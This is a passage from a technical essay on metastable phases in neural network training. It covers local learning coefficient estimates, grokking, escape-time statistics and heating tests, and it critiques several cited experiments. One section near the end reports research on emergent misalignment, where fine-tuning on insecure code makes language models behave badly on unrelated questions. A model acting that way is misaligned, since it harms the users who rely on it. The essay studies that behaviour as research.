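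For the generalizing solution, all the weights can move. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so only 3p − 1 directions per neuron affect the output. This gives an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 = 80,896, about three times the upper limit for the memorizing solution.

The comparison is not quite fair, because it freezes a layer in one case but not in the other. The sampler moves every weight, so its estimate for a memorizing network also includes directions in the first layer and can exceed 27,136. The generalizing value is also implausibly high for a simple solution. The network has 162,816 weights, so no solution could have an LLC above half that number, 81,408.

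The formula for the generalizing solution also cannot describe what the sampler measured. The training loss compares about 1,124 × 53 = 59,572 outputs with their targets. At a solution that fits all of them, the loss curves upward in at most 59,572 directions. If the remaining directions are flat, the LLC of the training loss is at most half that number, about 29,800, whether the network has memorized or generalized.

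Cullen and colleagues call 80,896 a reference value for a generic solution and suggest that a trained network may have fewer effective neurons. Neurons whose incoming weights are multiples of each other act as one, and neurons with zero weights have no effect. With K_eff effective neurons, the formula becomes K_eff(3p − 1)/2. Its value is below 27,136 only if K_eff is at most 343, about a third of the 1,024 neurons.

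The paper doesn't count effective neurons, and another of its results makes the explanation harder to accept. For a fixed modulus, the final LLC grew in proportion to the network's width. Cullen and colleagues take this as evidence that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant neurons added. The two claims are compatible if the number of effective neurons is a roughly constant fraction of the width, which a direct count could check.

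The claim that the memorizing solution has a higher LLC therefore depends on the measured curves, and it may not hold for other tasks. Lakkapragada mentions a regression problem in which a wide network that memorized had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalized. The two models have different parameter spaces, so their LLCs can't be used to rank them as phases of one network. But the result is a reason not to treat a high LLC as a sign of memorization.

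### A general solution that transformers abandon

Networks can also move from a general solution to a memorized one. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights make up the task and stay the same within a sequence. The transformer must predict each y from the pairs before it.

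Carroll and colleagues drew the tasks from a fixed list of M tasks, where M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and trained another network on an unlimited supply. Two strategies work well. Ridge regression estimates the task from the pairs alone, so it also handles new tasks. The memorizing strategy averages the M listed tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs better. It is the most accurate strategy possible on the training tasks but does badly on new ones.

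| Number of tasks (M) | Course of training over 150,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to the memorizing strategy |
| 16 to 128 | Toward ridge regression, then to the memorizing strategy |
| 182 and 256 | Ended between the two |
| 362 and above | To ridge regression, with no later departure |

The loss on new tasks shows the detour most clearly. In the networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, this loss fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose again. It was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and after 14,700 steps with 128.

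Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a tradeoff between loss and complexity that shifts during training. Memorizing gives a lower training loss than ridge regression, but as the list of tasks grows, this advantage shrinks and the memorizing solution should become more complex. The LLC estimates for the finished networks are broadly consistent with this. Among networks that memorized, the estimate rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the detours began. With only a few tasks, memorizing has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so it has lower free energy at every n. With more tasks, ridge regression has lower free energy at small n and memorizing does at large n.

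For example, suppose memorizing lowers the loss by 0.001 but raises the LLC by 50. The two terms balance at about 671,000 examples. If the loss advantage is ten times smaller, they balance at about 7.9 million. Each training step used 1,024 new sequences, so if each sequence counts as one example, the switch would come after about 650 steps in the first case and 7,750 in the second. The later switch in the second case matches the later departures seen with more tasks.

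The analogy is closer here than for the grokking networks, because the number of examples the network has seen grows during training, but Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative match.

The LLC evidence has gaps. The estimates for memorizing networks stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues take as a hint that those networks only partly implement the strategy. The value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on very many tasks. A network trained on 64 tasks has a different loss function, and nobody measured the LLC of ridge regression under that loss. Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC throughout training. It spiked around the switch in some networks, as the explanation predicts, but the spike was weak or absent in networks trained on more tasks, possibly because the LLC of every network was falling at that stage.

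### Plateaus in the LLC during training

If a network stays in one phase for a while and then moves to another, its LLC curve should flatten during each phase. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this idea to divide training into stages. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and calculated its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time. They placed boundaries between stages where the slope was close to zero.

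They applied this method to a language model with about 3 million parameters and found five stages:

| Steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | To predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the one before it |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common phrases, and the use of a token's position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | To attend to the previous token, in two of its attention heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | To continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text |
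| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

A smaller transformer, trained on regression with unlimited tasks, also went through five stages. It first learned to predict zero for every input, then to use the earlier pairs. During the next two stages, its LLC fell, many of its internal weights shrank to zero, and its predictions for unusually large inputs got worse. Hessian statistics did not clearly show the boundaries between stages.

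The LLC can reveal changes that are hard to see in the loss, which makes it useful for testing for metastability. But a stage boundary is weaker evidence of metastability than a long stay in a phase. Any smooth curve that switches from rising to falling has zero slope at the turn, even if it never pauses. The language model's LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so a boundary would appear at the start of that stage whether or not the network had paused there. A long stretch in which both the loss and the LLC stay flat would be convincing evidence of a pause.

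Most of these checkpoints are also not minima, so their estimates are not true LLCs, although a strong enough pull toward each checkpoint kept the estimates stable. Hoogland and colleagues note that existing theories of stagewise learning do not account for stages where the LLC falls. A falling LLC at constant loss would lower the free energy, so a network in such a stage may be moving toward equilibrium.

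### When every seed falls into the same trap

The most serious weakness of comparing seeds is that all the runs may end up in the same metastable phase. Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer language model from ten seeds and got remarkably similar LLCs at the end. This is weaker evidence for a single preferred solution than it seems, because Hoogland and colleagues studied a very similar model and found that runs with other seeds go through similar stages. If ten of their networks had been stopped at step 900, the LLCs would probably have been close together too, even though further training would have changed all ten networks.

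More seeds help only if each run has a real chance of reaching a different solution. If a third of runs reach a second solution, as in Lakkapragada's grokking experiments, the chance that every run misses it is 13% with five seeds and about 2% with ten. If no run can reach it in the available time, the estimates will agree but be wrong, however many seeds are used. Changing the optimizer or the scale of the initial weights may then reveal more than adding seeds.

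The regression transformers are a likely example of such a trap. Every network trained on 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression, although memorizing any finite list of tasks would give a lower loss. Training used 153.6 million sequences, so raising the LLC by 100 adds a penalty of 1,885 nats, which a loss just 0.000012 lower per sequence would offset. If a transformer of this size can represent the memorizing strategy accurately enough, the networks just above the threshold were probably metastable under the posterior.

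Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations without settling on one. Smaller transformers stopped memorizing at slightly lower numbers of tasks, which suggests that limited capacity plays some part. Too little training is also possible, but networks near the threshold came closest to ridge regression after about 30,000 steps and then trained for about 120,000 more. The networks may also have become harder to change once many internal weights had shrunk to zero. All these runs shared one seed and one set of initial weights, so runs from other starting points might have ended differently.

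### Symmetric copies and training settings

Runs with different seeds can also appear to have reached different solutions when they have reached the same one. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function, so a network with 1,024 hidden neurons has 1,024! equivalent arrangements. Two runs that end in different arrangements are far apart in parameter space, and there may be a high barrier between them. That barrier isn't evidence that either run is metastable, because both arrangements have the same loss and, as long as the prior treats the neurons alike, the same free energy.

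The loss–LLC plot mostly avoids this problem. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, such as relabeling neurons, leave the LLC unchanged. But an estimate depends on distances in parameter space, which some symmetries change. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² has an LLC of ½ at every minimum, but the curvature across the valley is 4 at a = b = 1 and 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. With nβ = 30 and γ = 100, the quadratic formula gives estimates of 0.27 at the first point and 0.49 at the second, although both points represent the same function. In a network with thousands of such directions, differences in scale alone could produce two clusters.

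Training settings also shift the LLC. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024, and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, with five seeds for each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower LLCs and better test accuracy, even though the training loss was close to zero in most runs. If we pooled these runs in one plot, we might mistake the effect of the learning rate for two competing phases.

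Part of that effect may reflect longer training. All the learning-rate runs lasted 30,000 steps, so the sum of the learning rates was 150 at the lowest setting and 6,000 at the highest. Momentum of 0.9 causes the same problem because it makes the effective step about ten times larger. The batch-size comparison is cleaner because every run had the same learning rate and number of steps, so it is the best evidence that noise itself lowers the estimated LLC.

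Even then, a lower estimate need not mean a different phase. The chains were so short that directions with curvature far below about 0.4 contributed little to the estimate. SGD with more noise tends to settle where the loss is less sharply curved, so fewer directions have enough curvature to contribute, and the estimate could fall while the true LLC stays the same.

Cullen and colleagues found a similar pattern in grokking, where higher learning rates were associated with lower LLC peaks and less severe grokking. They define severity as the average gap between training and test accuracy over the run, but set it to zero if test accuracy ends below 95%. So a network that stays in the memorizing solution until training stops gets the lowest possible score, even though it is the most likely to be metastable. A study of metastability should count such runs separately.

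### Different solutions with the same LLC

A single cluster can also contain two solutions, because very different functions can have the same LLC. The 5+-gon and the 6-gon, for example, have the same LLC and differ only in loss. In the regression transformers, the LLC of the memorizing networks rises with the number of tasks and passes that of ridge regression, so the two strategies have about the same LLC near the crossing. Their losses also get closer as tasks are added, so the two could look like one cluster on a plot with a few noisy estimates.

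Comparing the networks' behavior is a better way to tell such solutions apart. Carroll and colleagues ran all their transformers on the same 512 sequences and compared the predictions with those of the two ideal strategies. The differences were largest for the first few pairs in each sequence, where the network has little evidence about the task. The researchers also measured the loss on tasks outside the training list, where ridge regression works but the memorizing strategy fails. For other kinds of networks, a good first test is to compare outputs on inputs unlike the training data, where solutions that fit the training set equally well are most likely to disagree.

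## Continuing training and timing the escape

Training networks from different seeds shows which solutions training can reach. To find out how long a particular network will stay in its current solution, one can copy it many times, continue training every copy and record when each one leaves. The spread of these times also helps identify whether a barrier or a saddle was holding the network, because escape times vary much more with a barrier.

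### Running the copies

1. Save the network together with the optimizer's internal state, such as its momentum.
2. Fix the learning rate, batch size and L2 strength. If the learning rate kept decaying, exits would become less likely over time.
3. Make 20 to 50 copies, and give each one a different random order of batches.
4. Decide in advance what counts as an exit.
5. Train each copy until it exits or reaches a time limit, and record the time in either case.

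Only the batch order should differ between copies. If the initial weights differ too, the spread of escape times reflects both the noise and the starting point. Two copies with the same batch order make a useful control. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), pairs of networks trained with identical seeds and deterministic computation stayed identical. If a control pair diverges, something other than the batch order is adding randomness.

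Full-batch training has no batch noise, so all the copies would follow the same path and the test would be pointless. But if a plateau ends under full-batch training, batch noise can't have pushed the network over a barrier.

Ersoy and Wiesner counted an exit when the test error fell below the midpoint between its plateau and its value at the better solution. This works if the better solution is known. A spike in the loss is not enough to count as an exit, because the network may fall back to the old solution. Running full-data gradient descent from the copy's current position shows whether it does.

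Another check is to measure the loss along the straight line between the copy and the original network. *The Butterfly Effect* uses 11 evenly spaced points and measures how far the loss rises above a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. If there is no rise, the copy has probably not crossed a barrier. A rise is weaker evidence that it has crossed one, since a curved path between the two networks might avoid the rise.

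### What the waiting times show

Escape times over a single barrier are roughly exponentially distributed, so their standard deviation is about equal to their mean. Some copies escape almost at once, and about 5% take more than three times the mean.

Exit times from a saddle vary much less. A theorem in *Noise-induced phase slips, log-periodic oscillations, and the Gumbel distribution* (2014) gives their distribution for weak noise. Regardless of the noise level, the standard deviation works out to about 1.11 divided by the growth rate (the learning rate times the downward curvature). For the earlier saddle with a growth rate of 0.0005 per step, the standard deviation is about 2,200 steps, only 8% of the typical exit time of 27,600 steps.

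| What holds the network | Standard deviation divided by mean | Share of copies still in place |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier | About 1 | Shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time |
| A saddle | Well below 1 | Stays near 100%, then drops quickly |
| Traps of different depths | Above 1 | Drops quickly at first, then slowly |

With K copies, the sampling error of this ratio for exponential times is about 1/√K, so twenty copies can distinguish a ratio of 1 from 0.08 but not from 0.8. Plotting the logarithm of the share of copies still in place against time also helps, because exponential times give a straight line.

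The calculation has to include copies that reach the time limit without escaping. If escape times are exponentially distributed, the best estimate of the escape rate is the number of exits divided by the total time that all the copies spent in the phase. For example, if 31 of 50 copies leave within 20,000 epochs and the total time in the phase is 640,000 epochs, the estimated mean escape time is 640,000/31, or about 20,600 epochs, with an error of about 18%.

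The times can also be misleading if they measure how long a run takes to reach a particular solution instead of how long it takes to leave the old one. In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) simulated a loss with two parameters and three minima. They started 500 runs per learning rate near the middle minimum and timed how long each took to reach the best one. The distribution of times had two peaks because some runs went there directly, while others first fell into a deeper trap on the far side and had to climb back out. The time spent escaping that trap dominated the average, although no run had started in it.

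### Plateaus that end at a predictable time

Barak, Edelman and colleagues used exit times in this way to test an explanation of a training plateau. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), they trained networks to compute the parity of a few bits hidden in a longer string. The error stays near chance for a long time and then drops quickly. One explanation is that SGD wanders randomly until it finds the right bits. If so, success would be most likely at the very start, and a few lucky runs would finish early.

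Barak and colleagues found no such early successes in a million random trials. They also trained repeatedly from the same initial weights with different batches, which is nearly the copying procedure described above. Finishing times varied much less among runs with the same initial weights than between runs with different ones. They conclude that SGD makes steady progress that isn't visible in the loss. Their networks received new examples at every step, so the result doesn't directly apply to a network trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset.

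The plateau before grokking also tends to end at a predictable time, at least with full-batch training. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using three seeds at each of six levels of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step.

| Weight decay | Mean steps to generalization | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 23,618 | 0.16 |
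| 0.2 | 88,033 | 27,091 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 4,250 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 6,064 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 5,008 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 864 | 0.10 |

Three exponentially distributed waiting times would have a ratio of 0.31 or less only about one time in ten, so six ratios that low in a row are strong evidence against an exponential distribution. The times were roughly proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23, so halving the weight decay made the plateau about 2.3 times longer. This power law fitted much better than a formula in which the logarithm of the time is linear in weight decay.

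Yang interprets the plateau as a slow exit from a saddle. The regular times support this interpretation, but a slow drift along a valley could produce equally regular times, and the calculated instability is in a statistical probe attached to the network's activations, not in the training loss.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found even less variation in networks with two hidden layers. Across 10 combinations of settings, with five seeds each, the median ratio was 0.08 and the highest was 0.18. The runs started from different initial weights rather than from copies of one checkpoint, and different starting points would normally add variation.

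Kataria also fitted one waiting-time distribution to 356 runs with many different settings. The fitted shape parameter was 1.4, where 1 means exponential and higher values mean more regular times. A ratio of 0.08 at fixed settings would correspond to a shape of about 16. Pooling runs with different settings can therefore make a predictable delay look almost random if the model only partly accounts for those differences.

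### When no copy leaves

If every copy is still in place at the time limit, the result gives an upper bound on the escape rate. Suppose K independent copies each run for time T, and each has a constant escape rate r. The probability that none leaves is exp(−rKT), which equals 5% when rKT is 3.0. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

r ≤ 3 / (K × T)

Training 50 copies for 20,000 epochs each gives a million epochs in total, so the mean escape time is at least about 330,000 epochs. If the mean were 330,000 epochs, a copy trained for another 20,000 would have a 6% chance of escaping.

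This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The escape rate is constant from the start, so the network has settled and is not near a saddle.
- The copies receive independent noise.
- The learning rate, batch size, L2 strength and data stay the same.
- The check detects every exit.

The formula's most important assumption is that the exit rate is constant. Suppose the 50 copies are near the saddle described above, and none leaves within 20,000 steps. The formula then gives a mean exit time of at least 330,000 steps, even though nearly all of the copies would leave by step 35,000. Fifty short runs can replace one long run only when a copy's chance of leaving doesn't depend on how long it has already run, so it is worth letting a few copies run much longer than the rest.

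Time limits weaken some published claims that a solution is permanent. Kataria stopped training at 150,000 steps, when 59 of the 356 completed runs had not generalized. Fewer than 60% of runs with a weight decay of 0.1 had generalized, and Kataria conjectures that memorizing solutions are stable below a weight decay of about 1. But Yang's transformers took about 147,000 steps on average to generalize at a weight decay of 0.1. The architectures differ, so the times need not match, but a slow transition can easily look like a stable solution if training stops at 150,000 steps.

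The same applies to Yang's control without weight decay, in which three runs did not generalize in 50,000 steps. Even if the waiting times were exponential, they would only show that the mean wait is at least 50,000 steps. The runs with a weight decay of 0.2 took longer than that to generalize.

Earlier work on transformers stopped training after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning still looked permanent. In-context learning means using examples in the input to answer a question, rather than recalling an answer stored in the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained for longer in the same setting and found that in-context learning disappeared as recall gradually replaced it. The training loss was still falling during this change, so the change is not evidence of a barrier.

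Leaving out runs that have not transitioned when training ends causes a different error, because it makes the average waiting time too short. For example, Lakkapragada's test of free energy against transition times included only the 168 of 500 networks that grokked before training ended. If all 500 had the same exponential waiting time, a 33.6% success rate would imply a mean of about 2.4 run lengths. The average among the successful runs would be only 0.47 run lengths, about a fifth of the true mean. Dropping the slow runs also removes much of the variation that free energy was supposed to explain.

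The hypothesis behind that test is also hard to interpret, because Lakkapragada's formula implies a positive slope if the inverse temperature is positive, but Lakkapragada counts a negative slope as support. A better test would include the unfinished runs and estimate the barrier.

### The trapped linear network

Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment, the opening example of a trapped network, is the most direct attempt to time escapes over a barrier. They trained a linear network with three layers of weights on 512 examples. The input-output correlation is 0.9 for the stronger of its two features and 0.8 for the weaker.

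To create the trap, they trained with an L2 strength of 0.361, just high enough to eliminate the weaker feature, and then lowered it to 0.32. They continued training with a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64, and repeated the experiment with 50 seeds. The escape took 5,500 epochs, as already described. Networks that started with neither feature took more than 7,000 epochs to learn one and more than 10,000 to learn both.

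They then measured escape times at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, again with 50 seeds each. By the Kramers-Arrhenius law, the logarithm of the mean escape time should increase linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate. A straight line fitted the data well, with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit), and its slope gave a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05. They calculated a barrier of only about 0.003 from the loss formula. They attribute the fiftyfold difference to the many other directions in parameter space.

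### Checking the barrier

The paper's own equations give a different barrier and a different preferred solution. The numbers in this check are calculated from those equations; Ersoy and Wiesner do not report them.

Let u be the strength with which the network has learned the weaker feature, so that u = 0 in the trapped state. If the three layers contribute equally, each has a weight of u^(1/3), and their squares add up to 3u^(2/3). At an L2 strength of 0.32, the total loss minus its value in the trapped state is

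u²/2 − 0.8u + 0.48u^(2/3)

This rises from zero to a peak of 0.028 at u = 0.093, then falls to a minimum of 0.020 at u = 0.343. So the saddle is near 0.093, not at the paper's value of 0.41, and the barrier is about 0.028 instead of 0.003. More importantly, the minimum with both features has a higher total loss than the trapped state, because the penalty outweighs the improvement in prediction.

| L2 strength | Barrier out of the trapped state | Loss with both features, minus trapped loss |
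|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.028 | +0.020 |
| 0.295 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.00002 | −0.28 |

The two solutions have equal loss at an L2 strength of 0.295. By the formula, the trapped state therefore has the lower loss at 0.32, although Ersoy and Wiesner call it metastable. Free energy also depends on how broad each basin is, so a much broader basin could still favor the other solution, but their argument is about loss.

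The last row uses an L2 strength of 0.03 because a figure caption gives that value. At that value the solution with both features is clearly better, but the barrier almost disappears.

The code may also define the penalty differently. The paper's first loss formula leaves out the factor of 3, while its formulas for the saddle and the barrier include it. The measured transitions suggest that the factor belongs in the loss. With the factor included, the features should disappear at L2 strengths of 0.351 and 0.411, close to the observed 0.36 and 0.42. In this model, the losses are equal at 84% of the L2 strength at which the feature disappears. For the observed 0.36, that point is 0.302, still below 0.32.

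The many other directions cannot explain why the fitted barrier is so high. In Ersoy and Wiesner's formula, the correction for these directions is proportional to the temperature, so it becomes a constant when the law divides the barrier by the temperature. This constant shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope, which determines the fitted barrier. The correction's sign also appears to be reversed, because a pass broader than the starting basin speeds up escape, which corresponds to a lower effective barrier. An error in converting the learning rate into a temperature could change the slope, but it would have to be about fivefold to reconcile 0.15 with 0.028.

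### Where the noise comes from

It is also unclear how batch noise could have caused these escapes. In the trapped state, only one channel through the hidden layers carries a signal. The gradient for any other channel is multiplied by weights in that channel, which are all zero, so the gradient is zero on every batch and the weights stay at zero. If those weights start slightly above zero, the L2 penalty shrinks them by about 2.6% per step at a learning rate of 0.08 and a penalty strength of 0.32. After 500 epochs of eight steps each, they would be about 10⁴⁵ times smaller. This agrees with Wang and Jacot's result that SGD can lower the rank of such a network but not raise it.

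An escape after 5,500 epochs therefore suggests that the code does something the description leaves out. The parameter count also suggests this, because a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and two outputs has 140 weights, or 162 parameters with biases, not the reported 170.

Ersoy and Wiesner also report a delayed escape that looks more like ordinary grokking. They trained a network on only 25 examples at an L2 strength of 0.0025, and it learned the weaker feature after about 1,500 epochs. The stated batch size is 64, so unless the code drew examples with replacement, every batch contained the whole training set and there was no batch noise. The barrier at this L2 strength would be only about 0.00000001. If the unused weights started at about 0.01, then according to the equations they would grow without any noise and complete the transition in roughly 1,500 steps. A slow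 start near a saddle is therefore a simpler explanation than escape over a barrier.

The good linear fit also doesn't settle whether there is a barrier. Without one, a downhill path takes a number of epochs proportional to 1/(learning rate). Fitting a straight line in the same way to such times at the sweep's five learning rates would give an R² of 0.91. The measured R² of 0.991 is higher, but the spread of the individual times would be a stronger test. If a barrier caused the delay, the 50 times at each learning rate should have a standard deviation close to their mean.

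As in the toy model of superposition, an exit doesn't show which solution is the equilibrium one. According to the formula, the solution with both features is the less favored one, and the barrier to going back from it is only 0.009.

### Noise that depends on the loss

The standard escape law assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2021) derives a different law for networks trained with squared error. When such a network fits its examples well, their gradients are small, so the average gradient differs little between batches. The noise is then roughly proportional to the loss, and it is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.

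Let L₀ be the loss at the minimum and L₁ the loss at the pass. Ignoring a constant factor, the law becomes

escape time ∝ (L₁ / L₀)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

B is the batch size, η the learning rate and h the curvature at the minimum along the escape path. The effective dimension n is the number of directions with substantial curvature.

The escape time depends on the ratio of the losses, not their difference. Suppose the exponent is 20. A climb from 0.10 to 0.11 multiplies the escape time by 1.1²⁰, or about 7. A climb from 0.01 to 0.02 is equally high but multiplies it by 2²⁰, or about a million. So a network with a very low training loss may stay in its solution much longer than the height of the barrier would suggest. At zero loss, batch noise disappears and the network cannot leave.

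The logarithm of the escape time is still linear in B/η, so a straight line like Ersoy and Wiesner's fits both laws. But the slope is proportional to the barrier height under the standard law, while here it equals log(L₁/L₀)/h. Distinguishing the laws requires comparing minima with different losses as well as varying the learning rate. Ersoy and Wiesner mention this correction and correctly note that it keeps the relationship linear, but that does not justify using the slope as a loss difference.

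Mori and colleagues tested their formula by training a network with one hidden layer of 10 units to classify 10,000 handwritten digits as odd or even. After 100,000 steps the loss was almost steady at 0.035. They then started 100 training runs from this network at each setting, with batches of 10, and measured how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds.

The times followed the predicted power law. The largest curvature was 95.6, and an effective dimension of 9 fit best. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, these values give an exponent of about 7, so the loss would take about 120 times as long to double as to reach a threshold just above its starting value.

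This procedure resembles the copying test, but it does not time escapes, because the loss can exceed a threshold without the network reaching a pass. The network may then slide back to the same minimum. Mori and colleagues also found the predicted power law in linear regression, where the loss has only one minimum and so escape is impossible. The experiments support their account of the noise more directly than their formula for crossing a barrier.

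### Extrapolating across learning rates

If escape takes too long at the original learning rate, one can measure the escape time at higher rates and extrapolate. One should then measure time as epochs multiplied by the learning rate, to separate the effect of larger steps from that of noise.

Suppose the batch size is 64, and the mean escape time is 2,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.04 and 12,000 at 0.02. Halving the learning rate raises B/η from 1,600 to 3,200 and the rescaled time (η times the number of epochs) from 80 to 240, so the rescaled time triples when B/η increases by 1,600. At a learning rate of 0.01, B/η is 6,400, which is two more increases of 1,600. The predicted rescaled time is therefore 240 × 9 = 2,160, or 216,000 epochs. Extrapolating the unscaled times in the same way would give 432,000 epochs, twice as long.

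Extrapolation magnifies the errors in the mean exit times. If each mean comes from 30 exits, its error is about 18%, but the extrapolated time is uncertain by a factor of almost two. Measuring at a third learning rate would show whether the points lie on a line, but a relationship that is straight over a narrow range may still curve outside it.

A higher learning rate can change more than the temperature. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) reports simulations in which escape was fastest at an intermediate learning rate, so a larger step does not always speed up escape. Large steps can also make a sharp minimum unstable, so the network could leave a minimum that it would never leave at the original learning rate. Reducing the batch size raises the noise without changing the step size, so it is usually a cleaner way to speed up escape.

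The law also requires the same barrier to control escape at every temperature. Azizian and colleagues show that a deep trap elsewhere can determine the average time to reach the best solution. The trap may have little effect at high noise, but the time needed to escape it grows fastest as the noise falls. An extrapolation from high noise could therefore greatly underestimate the average time to reach the best solution, even if it predicts the first exit correctly.

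Ersoy and Wiesner's two experiments are hard to explain with a single law. The 5,500-epoch escape was at a learning rate of 0.08, 16 times the highest rate in their sweep. At a learning rate of 0.005, the shorter steps alone would raise the escape time to 88,000 epochs, and the lower noise would raise it further. At 0.0005, it would be at least 880,000 epochs. The sweep would have needed runs much longer than the 20,000-epoch trapping runs to observe those escapes. It is safer to treat the 5,500-epoch result and the linear fit as separate findings.

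### Attempts with language models

Timing escapes from 50 copies of a large language model would be very expensive, and there are few comparable experiments. The closest are on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Such a model might be stuck, and might be able to fit the same examples equally well while behaving better elsewhere.

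Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such an alternative by training with 29 learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None produced a strong run that behaved better on unrelated questions and had a similar or lower training loss.

That gives no sign that the broadly misaligned solution is metastable, but it is weak evidence that the solution is at equilibrium, because the schedules covered only one model and one kind of training data. The runs also did not measure how long a settled model stays in its solution, so the no-exit bound does not apply.

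Experiments that reverse the misalignment are easier to misread. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to make misaligned models behave well again almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length between the two sets of examples. When the researchers removed that difference and kept the meaning the same, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

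Even a genuine reversal of this kind would not be an escape from a metastable state, because new examples change the loss and the old solution may no longer be a minimum. To time an escape in a language model, researchers would have to continue training on the original data and test behavior with questions that do not depend on superficial features such as length.

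## Raising the noise, sweeping a setting both ways, and starting from both solutions

If every copy of a network stays in its solution until the time limit, the network may be at equilibrium, or its escape time may be too long to measure. Adding noise raises the temperature, which shortens escape times exponentially. One can also change a setting such as the L2 strength and then change it back, or start a second network from a known better solution and see whether the two runs ever agree.

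### Heating and cooling

A heating test goes as follows:

1. Record the network's loss and its outputs on a fixed set of inputs.
2. Make at least 20 copies and raise the temperature, either with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or Gaussian noise added to every step.
3. Hold the copies at that temperature.
4. Return to the original settings over a period at least as long as the hold.
5. Finish with full-data gradient descent, and compare each copy's loss and outputs with the original's.

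Outputs are better than weights for this comparison because a heated network can return to the same function with its neurons in a different order.

Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch size heats the network only if there is batch noise to amplify. At zero loss there is none, so one has to add noise explicitly. Wang and Jacot point out that with an L2 penalty, some batch noise remains even at the minimum.

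### Heating changes which solution is preferred

Raising the temperature lowers the effective number of examples, nβ, so it has nearly the same effect on the free energy formula as discarding data. In the polygon example, the 6-gon has lower free energy only above 601 examples. With 1,000 examples, any temperature above about 1.66 (1,000/601) makes the 5-gon the preferred phase.

| Temperature (1/β) | Effective examples (nβ) | Preferred phase | Odds |
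|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6-gon | 1,700 to 1 |
| 1.25 | 800 | 6-gon | 39 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 667 | 6-gon | 3.3 to 1 |
| 1.66 | 601 | neither | even |
| 2 | 500 | 5-gon | 6 to 1 |
| 2.5 | 400 | 5-gon | 34 to 1 |

Suppose we heat 100 copies of a 5-gon to a temperature of 2 and hold them there until they reach equilibrium. About 14 will then be 6-gons. If we cool them too fast for further crossings, the other 86 end up as 5-gons, so the 5-gon looks stable although it is metastable at the original temperature. If we do the same with 100 copies of the 6-gon, about 86 end up as 5-gons, so the 6-gon looks metastable although it is the equilibrium phase. In both cases, the final mix reflects the temperature at which crossings stopped.

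Slower cooling helps only if the copies still cross the barrier below a temperature of 1.66, and in larger networks they may not. The first worked example had 3,000 examples and a barrier of 0.01 in the loss. Its phases A and B have equal free energy at 1,885 effective examples, so B remains the preferred phase up to a temperature of 1.59. At 1.59, the barrier is still 18.9 in units of the temperature. Heating has cut the escape time by a factor of about 70,000, but the barrier still lengthens it by a factor of about 150 million.

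These temperatures apply to a posterior sampler. For SGD, a rough conversion comes from matching its noise to that of Langevin dynamics. If v is the variance of single-example gradients in some direction, B the batch size and η the learning rate, the temperature of SGD relative to the posterior's is

nηv / (2B)

With 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 64 and v = 1, this is about 39, so training was already far hotter than the posterior before anyone raised the noise. With v = 0.01, it is about 0.4. Because v varies between directions and shrinks as the fit improves, no single conversion factor applies to a whole network.

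Heating copies of both solutions at the same temperature avoids most of the ambiguity. If only two phases matter, then in the long run as many copies must move from A to B as from B to A. Therefore

share of B / share of A = rate of moves from A to B / rate of moves from B to A

If 5-gons take 3,000 steps on average to become 6-gons, and 6-gons take 10,000 steps to become 5-gons, then 6-gons are favored by 3.3 to 1 at that temperature. The formula holds for both SGD and posterior sampling, although the two may give different odds. With three or more phases, SGD can circulate from A to B to C and back to A, so the formula may not hold for each pair.

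### Heating that led to a higher total loss

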